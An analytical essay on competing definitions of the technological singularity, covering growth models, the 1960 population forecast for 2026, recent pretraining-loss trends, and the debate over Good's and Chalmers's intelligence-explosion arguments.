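# The technological singularity as a threshold: competing definitions, the limit of human checking, and the objections

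## What the word singularity has meant and what a threshold definition must specify

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history that machine intelligence would bring about. Writers disagree about which event would mark it. Some choose the moment when growth becomes infinite, others the moment when machines overtake people or start to improve themselves, and others the point past which nobody can forecast what comes next. Another candidate is the checking limit, the point past which no human expert can judge whether a machine's result is correct. These events could happen decades apart, and some may never happen. Several technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, and whether they were right depended heavily on which event they meant.

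### How the word came into use

The word entered print in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by a friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave the subject only one sentence.

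In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasoned that such a machine could therefore design even better machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He dates his first printed use of the idea to an opinion piece in *Omni* in January 1983 (*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). The idea spread through his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in which he predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

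The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life (reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*).

### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it has no value, and its size grows without bound as x approaches zero. The absolute value of x also has a singularity at zero, because its graph turns a sharp corner there, even though nothing becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, used this looser sense, explaining the name as a place where some regularity is lost and adding that nothing need become infinite. Some people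 have nonetheless dismissed the whole idea, arguing that nothing physical reaches infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, called this an unfortunate assumption, since few if any writers think infinite progress plausible.

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves wildly, neither settling on a value nor climbing steadily to infinity. Both men would have known the term, but nothing in the memoir indicates that either meant it in that sense.

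In physics, "singularity" is a term from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime, such as the one generally found at the centre of a black hole. The most widely accepted criterion is the existence of a path that cannot be continued, so that a traveller on it would run out of spacetime after a finite time. Physicists have no entirely satisfactory strict definition. Many also think singularities mark where the theory fails, which would make them a feature of the theory and perhaps not of the world. Vinge's 1993 essay has the same ambiguity, because he calls the singularity both a point where existing models fail and a point where a new reality takes over.

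A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that no light or signal can cross from the inside. The horizon surrounds the singularity and is distinct from it, though writers on technology often merge the two. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for the think tank Sapience Project, traces the technological usage to black holes and not to mathematics, while Vinge's own account lists both. The report draws mostly on the horizon. On this picture, people living before the singularity cannot see what follows it, much as an outside observer cannot see into a black hole. The singularity is then a limit on what certain observers can know, and no quantity has to become infinite.

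Some mathematical singularities are artefacts of the chosen measure. Longitude is a bad coordinate at the North Pole, so when someone walks straight across the pole, their longitude jumps by 180 degrees even though they have taken an ordinary step. A singularity in history could be an artefact too. Eden describes superintelligence as a level of ability at which IQ scores become meaningless, so a graph of average IQ would show a radical break. That break might reflect only the limits of IQ tests.

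### Some terms from AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people at virtually all intellectual work, not just in one domain such as chess. A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI, with little human help. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise in machine ability that this process is supposed to cause. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve itself: software, chip technology, and chip production. It predicts that AI will automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories.

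A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

### Three attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided writers on the singularity into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

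- *Accelerating Change* (Kurzweil) starts from the observation that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, technology follows smooth curves, and one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
- *Event Horizon* (Vinge) holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable.
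- *Intelligence Explosion* (Good, and Yudkowsky himself) holds that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out forecasts past that point. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would stop following the old trend once faster minds were doing the research.

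Sandberg's list is longer, with nine meanings from the literature that differ a good deal in whether they suggest a historical threshold.

| Meaning | What happens | Where a line could lie |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Nowhere in particular |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology | Nowhere in particular |
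| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Where the loop begins to sustain itself |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | The first such mind |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds defeat forecasting | Where forecasts fail |
| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity | The shift, if it is abrupt |
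| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | The crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The midpoint of the curve |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | The date when it does |

He thought most usage fell into three groups, which are close to Yudkowsky's schools. He also noticed that writers disagree about whether the singularity is an event, a process, or just the long historical trend.

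None of the nine includes the checking limit. Vinge comes nearest in his 2005 talk, where he briefly mentions the notion that progress may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid, but he does so to compare it with the singularity. Incomprehension also differs from a failure of checking, because a person can establish that a result is correct without understanding why it holds or what it means.

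Eden took the opposite approach and looked for what the accounts share. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three marks: superintelligence, acceleration in some quantity, and a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. This describes the typical account well, but it seems too strong as a claim about every careful one. Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a discontinuity spread over decades is hard to tell apart from fast but continuous change. He also reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts two of the marks, acceleration and superintelligence, but denies that the next step would matter more than earlier leaps in complexity.

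Eden's other complaint is that writers differ on who becomes superintelligent. Some mean machines, and others mean people enhanced by technology. He observes that writers often present the machine version as a catastrophe and the enhancement version as a deliverance. Vinge's 1993 essay covers both. Two of its four routes to superhuman intelligence are better computers and computer networks, and the other two are close human-computer interfaces and changes to human biology.

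### Why the meanings are not interchangeable

Superintelligence does not require accelerating progress. In Sandberg's deliberately simple model, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly from a very low start, Y(t) = a + bt. Machines pass people at time t = (X − a)/b, with no change in their rate of improvement. Observers might still be shocked, because if they are bad at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own, they will notice almost no progress for years and then see what looks like a sudden leap through the human range.

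Acceleration does not need superintelligence either. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only more technical riches than people could ever properly absorb. By Vinge's definition, the event in Ulam's sentence might happen without being a singularity.

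The definitions also imply different dates. Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045, so a reader who equates the singularity with AGI will judge his prediction true or false sixteen years before he would. Evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another. For example, a steep rise in computing power per dollar is good evidence for accelerating change but does little to show whether machines can take over their own design.

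### Four questions for a threshold definition

A threshold definition places the singularity where some quantity or ability crosses a stated line. Anyone who offers one owes answers to four questions:

1. What does one measure?
2. Where does the line lie?
3. For whom is it a line?
4. Why would crossing it be decisive?

The choice of measure matters because the possible measures can change at different rates. Eden's survey of what writers have claimed to be accelerating includes intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate at which systems use energy. Computing can get much cheaper in a decade when the economy grows slowly. A badly chosen measure can also produce a break where nothing unusual happened, as longitude does at the pole.

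A threshold is defined precisely enough if two people with the same data would agree on whether the world has crossed it. "Infinite" meets that standard, but Kurzweil's "so rapid" does not, and Good's "far surpass" doesn't specify by how much. This vagueness matters little in an essay meant to draw attention to a possibility, but it becomes a problem when someone claims that the threshold has been crossed, because no evidence could settle the claim.

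A threshold definition must specify whom the threshold applies to, which is easy to overlook. Sandberg notes that a singularity might be local, where one system or a small group advances rapidly, or global, where the whole economy does. Limits on knowledge depend even more on the observer. A team with a year and a proof checker might be able to verify a proof that no individual specialist could, so it matters whether the threshold is defined for a single expert, a profession, or people working with machines.

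A decisive turning point is a moment when something happens that changes the later course of events greatly and irreversibly. A definition cannot by itself show that a moment is such a turning point; that takes a separate argument. Yudkowsky raised this objection to an old FAQ of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement, which defined the singularity as the inflexion point, the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what makes that an interesting point in history "apart from its definition".

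Sandberg's equation for this kind of growth shows why the complaint is fair. Let X be the stock of knowledge and K everything that is knowable, and let knowledge grow at the rate r(K − X)X, where r is a constant. Growth is then fastest when X = K/2. This midpoint has a clear measure and an exact position that is the same for everyone, though nobody could locate it without knowing K. But knowledge grows at almost the same rate just before the midpoint as just after it, so nothing in particular happens there. A defender could reply, using a point of Sandberg's, that the whole transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one may be very brief by historical standards, and that the midpoint is a convenient label for it. That is reasonable, but then the transition is what matters, and any other date during it would work as well.

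## Definitions by growth: infinite, hyperbolic and exponential

The strictest threshold definition places the singularity at the date when some quantity becomes infinite. Most growth that people call explosive stays finite at every date, and exponential growth is the standard example.

### How growth can reach infinity in finite time

Suppose a quantity x always grows at 5% a year, so that dx/dt = 0.05x. If x starts at 1, then x = e^(0.05t). It doubles about every 14 years, however large it gets.

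If the growth rate itself rises in proportion to x, the equation becomes dx/dt = kx². With k = 0.05 a year, the growth rate is again 5% at the start, but it rises to 10% when x reaches 2 and 20% when x reaches 4. The solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), and its denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k, or 20 years. The curve is a hyperbola, so mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20.

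| Years from the start | Exponential: dx/dt = 0.05x | Hyperbolic: dx/dt = 0.05x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

The result is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. If dx/dt = kxⁿ and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite after 1/((n − 1)k) years. With k still at 0.05, that takes 20 years when n is 2 and 200 years when n is 1.1, and it never happens when n is 1. Growth can also outpace every exponential while x stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives the example dx/dt = kx ln x, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential, with a growth rate that rises forever.

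### What would become infinite

The AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserved the word "singularity" for an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and then separated three ideas that other writers tend to run together:

- In an *intelligence explosion*, intelligence rises rapidly and far beyond the human level.
- In an *intelligence singularity*, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.
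- In a *speed singularity*, computational resources become infinite in finite time.

The usual argument for a speed singularity, which Hutter takes from an early text by Yudkowsky, starts from the premise that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose AIs take over the research, and each doubling requires two years of the researchers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

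But a society can become faster without becoming more intelligent. Hutter imagines a simulated society whose operators speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings by the same factor. The inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. A speed singularity could therefore happen without anyone inside or outside the simulation observing an intelligence explosion.

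The choice of scale is a bigger problem for measuring intelligence than for measuring speed. In Hutter's chess example, perfect play counts as intelligence 1, and the best program available at each time t before 1 has intelligence t, so the programs improve steadily toward the maximum. But scoring a program of intelligence I as 1/(1 − I) gives the same programs scores of 1/(1 − t), which become infinite at t = 1. Conversely, plotting 1 − 1/x instead of x turns the hyperbola in the table into a straight line. A claim that intelligence will become infinite therefore means little until someone has justified the scale. Counts of people or computations leave much less room for such rescaling.

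Hutter also thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a true infinity. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching those limits would transform the world anyway. That seems right, but it shifts the interest from the infinite point to some large finite change before it.

The same problem affects Kendiukhov's two definitions. His *weak singularity* is the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and in his *strong singularity* machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong version because people who measure intelligence differently will disagree about when machines overtook humans, whereas a quantity approaching infinity passes any level they choose. This is true of the equation, but he accepts that no real machine will reach infinity. In practice, someone still has to pick a finite level, and people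 who measure intelligence differently will again disagree about when machines reach it.

In the first phase of his model, human engineers of fixed ability improve AI, and it grows exponentially. Once AI matches the engineers, it takes over their job, and growth switches to dA/dt = kA², where A is the level of AI. As an illustration, he measured AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and assumed that humans were 100 times ahead in 2019. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years and the strong one just over two years later, around 2030. Kendiukhov treats this date as a lower bound. The result depends mostly on the assumption about feedback, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, among others, doubts that machine intelligence will keep rising in this way. If the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of AI's ability, A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

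Random fluctuations can also remove the infinite point. When Kendiukhov added noise to the second phase with k = 0.05, some simulated runs exploded after roughly 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others did not explode within 200. (He puts the noise-free date at 25 periods, but his equation gives 20 from a start of 1, as in the table.) Noisy hyperbolic growth can also look exponential, so a record that looks exponential does not rule out an infinite point later.

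### Economic singularities

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar distinction for output in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), describing two types of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in double-exponential growth. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in hyperbolic growth.

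In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus defined the singularity more loosely, as a sharp acceleration of economic growth. As Kendiukhov points out, he did not distinguish growth that reaches infinity from growth that merely speeds up. Nordhaus asked how easily information technology can substitute for the economy's other inputs, including labour. If it substitutes easily, signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital should appear well before the acceleration. His tests tended to show that the singularity was not near. They used data from before the current kind of AI existed, so they are weak evidence about 2026, but the method is good because it looks for the mechanism that would produce the acceleration rather than just extending a curve.

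### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast that a quantity would become infinite at a finite date was about world population, not machines. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to that population. It is one of the few singularity forecasts precise enough to check easily.

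Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, so that numbers level off along an S-curve. That works for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different because they communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, so growth per head might rise with numbers. They wrote growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Solving the equation gives

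N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant, t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. With k so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola of the worked example, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. The 0.87 of a year gives 13 November.

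The formula typically differed from the data by about 7%. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, a much later work on models of this kind, still calls the description "extremely accurate". That seems generous for the early centuries, since the formula gives about 95 million people for AD 1 and modern estimates mostly start at around 170 million. Von Foerster and his colleagues were more impressed by the stability of the date. They reckoned that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also joked about running the formula backwards, which puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

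Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported at the time that he was using the equation to get attention. His paper called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to reduce the average family to just above two children.

The formula's values are easy to compute and to set beside the record.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual, approximately (billions) |
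|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

On the day itself the formula gave infinity, and the world had about 8.3 billion people.

The forecast did well for decades. A bibliography by the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Sources disagree about when the fit ended. Kendiukhov says the hyperbolic trend ended in about 1970, while the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says the population departed from the curve around 2000.

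Both dates can be right, because one concerns the growth rate and the other concerns the total population. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 0.99/(t₀ − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the late 1960s and has declined since. But the population was above the formula's prediction at the time of the peak, and it stayed above for about twenty years. During that period the forecast still looked sound if only the totals were compared, even though the growth rate was no longer rising as the formula required.

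Population growth slowed as birth rates fell, largely because people became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the departure from the model to its lack of any limit on resources. The model does lack one, but scarcity doesn't seem to be the main reason growth slowed. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that greater collective ability would lead to more births, but people used it for other things. A feedback loop can therefore stop well short of any physical limit. The predicted date was also less certain than its error bar implied, since the same post reports a reasonably good fit with population reaching infinity around 2100 and k = 1.17.

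### Why every moment on an exponential looks critical

Forecasts of machine intelligence use exponential curves more often than hyperbolic ones, and an exponential curve has no special date. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), and the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar one in 2026. From any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, so people at every date will feel that they live at the turning point.

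Since e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), moving s years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same constant, which is equivalent to relabelling the vertical axis. The "knee", where the curve seems to take off, therefore depends on how the graph is drawn, and on a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line. If growth is a steady 5% a year, the last 14 years have added about as much as all earlier time put together, but that was equally true a century ago.

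This shows that the shape of an exponential cannot supply a threshold, but something else can. A pan of water that warms smoothly reaches 100°C at a definite moment, and it boils then because of a property of water, not the shape of the temperature curve. Likewise, an exponential rise in machine ability would cross the human level on some date, which is how Kendiukhov's weak singularity arrives.

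### Whether a change in the growth rate is a threshold

Another reply is that the symmetry holds only while the growth rate is constant. If the rate changes, the moment of change is a real feature of the data that relabelling the axis cannot remove. A candidate for such a change appeared in November 2026.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number is key to understanding progress in AI, and published OpenAI's own record of it. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed that record for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5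 on a fixed sample from its own code. Two straight lines fit the results well, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gives to the right next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. There is also some doubt that the break is real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and notes that the test sample is small. The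 blog's author thinks this is possible but unlikely.

If the break is real, its cause matters more than its size. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up its own development, and METR's analysis should have included it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of ordinary human research, so the steep stretch reflects accumulated progress appearing all at once. The earlier data fit this quite well, since Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A nearly flat start also inflates the ratio. Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, and according to Techkoll, METR sees a less distinct acceleration there.

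Loss also captures only part of what models can do. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). METR researchers suggested on 5 December, as Techkoll reports, that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that this ability can drive test scores when loss barely changes. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke its trend and two broad capability indices did not, so whether that year contains a break depends on the measure.

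Measures of AI capability also show breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. But growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the laboratories separately and saw the slope double once at each, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic, with a roughly straight line before and after. This looks like two companies adopting the same technique at different times.

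A step of that kind contradicts the claim that every moment on the curve is alike, but it gives no reason to expect an infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising as the quantity rises, so one speed-up leads to the next. A single step followed by a new straight line doesn't have that pattern. OpenAI's loss data can't yet show whether more steps will follow, because the steep segment covers less than a year of models.

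## Definitions by machine ability and self-improvement

Whether one speed-up in AI leads to the next depends on who does the research, so many writers define the singularity by an event in AI rather than by growth curves. That event could be machines surpassing people, or machines starting to improve themselves with little human help.

Machine ability and self-improvement are easy to merge in one definition. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) places the singularity at the moment when people build a machine that can redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence then grows exponentially until it exceeds theirs by orders of magnitude. This definition requires both self-redesign and growth far beyond human intelligence, but either could happen without the other.

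Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth, since people, rather than the machines, might have to keep programming much of the progress. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described the opposite case, a system far below the human level overall that can still design a better system. His theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed but nobody had built. If such a program's gains ran out early, it would improve itself without ever surpassing people.

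### Good's argument

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion. Such a machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. The resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so the first one would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it.

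The claim about design follows from the definition, but the explosion also requires an assumption about the size of the improvements. If people built the first machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so each machine can be better than the last. But the improvements could shrink so fast that their total stays small.

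In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts how a teacher in a Berkeley audience showed the gap in Good's argument with a parody. Suppose people train a superteacher, who is better than every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit how far the process could go. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing AI is different.

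### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
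- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers therefore concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or unwillingness. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If the systems lack the capacity, the argument fails.

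Chalmers supported the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that observers would exist only on the planets where it did. Chalmers later gave the argument a secondary role. But the main dispute is no longer about this premise. Walsh predicted superhuman AI himself, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

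The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. A method is *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers noted, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible, since people could improve the algorithm and train for longer.

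Walsh objected to this last claim, writing that progress in learning algorithms had been neither fast nor easy, and that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at learning. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people, rather than the speech recognition systems, had improved deep learning. The observation was fair in 2016, but it doesn't refute the extension premise, which allows people to make the improvements over decades. It is a stronger objection to amplification, which requires machines to take over the work of improvement.

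Walsh also asked why the human level should be a tipping point, and whether that level means an average person or the smartest person ever. Chalmers's definitions answer the second question. On the first, his argument needs only that people can build something better than themselves at designing AI. Walsh anticipated this answer and objected that it assumes people are intelligent enough to start the process, which is part of what the argument has to prove. He is right that this assumption needs evidence, and evidence about AI research has since become available.

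### The premise that carries the weight

Amplification, the hard premise, rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He described it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It has to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

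Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence.

| Gain in each generation | Total after 49 generations | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 107 times the start | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.55 times the start | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times the start | never |

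In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit, but there is still no explosion in practice. So even if machines could keep improving, or human intelligence is far from the maximum, an explosion might not follow.

Walsh thought shrinking gains were more likely, because AI systems had typically progressed easily at first and then struggled. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar point against Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum step between generations, so shrinking steps are not a counterexample to its logic. That is correct, but the disagreement is then over whether machines will keep making steps of at least that size.

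Chalmers gave little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, so the thesis remains a conjecture.

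Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. His second is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

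But transistor counts kept doubling throughout those years because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad specifies that falling productivity means a *fixed* amount of research achieves less. In an intelligence explosion, the amount would grow, because the research produces more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether their work grows faster than the problems get harder.

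Bostrom expressed this as an equation, in which the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further unit of intelligence takes). He argued that recalcitrance might fall as machines improve, citing the history of computing, in which capacity doubled every 18 months under what he supposed was roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort had grown enormously and that intelligence had not doubled along with hardware. His reply removes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, but the equation is still a good way to state the disagreement.

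Thorstad's point about hardware also raises the question of how to measure intelligence. Circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponentially more computation had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. His argument is stronger when he asks believers for a measure that both grows exponentially and tracks the ability to design AI.

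Bottlenecks also limit how fast self-improvement can go. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time became instant and the rest did not speed up, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. AI research depends on chips, factories and energy, and their supply is hard to increase quickly. This is a strong argument against an explosion within days but a weaker one against a large change over years, because research at ten times the present speed would fit two decades of progress into two years.

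Walsh adds that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Chalmers argues that speed still matters a great deal once a machine is as able as a good scientist. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. Even if its algorithms were no better than theirs, its advantage over a person would resemble a person's over a dog. On this view, many fast machines could come close to AI++ even if the proportionality thesis failed.

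Walsh's remaining objections concern absolute limits. Physical laws may cap intelligence not far above the human level, and no amount of computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the physical limit. Undecidable problems matter less, because people can't solve them in general either, and a machine could far surpass people without solving them.

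Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and considers that too slow for the explosion that advocates describe. But twenty years is well within what Chalmers means by "soon after". Thorstad's reasons therefore count heavily against an explosion in days or months, but less against the version Chalmers stated.

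### AI doing AI research in 2026

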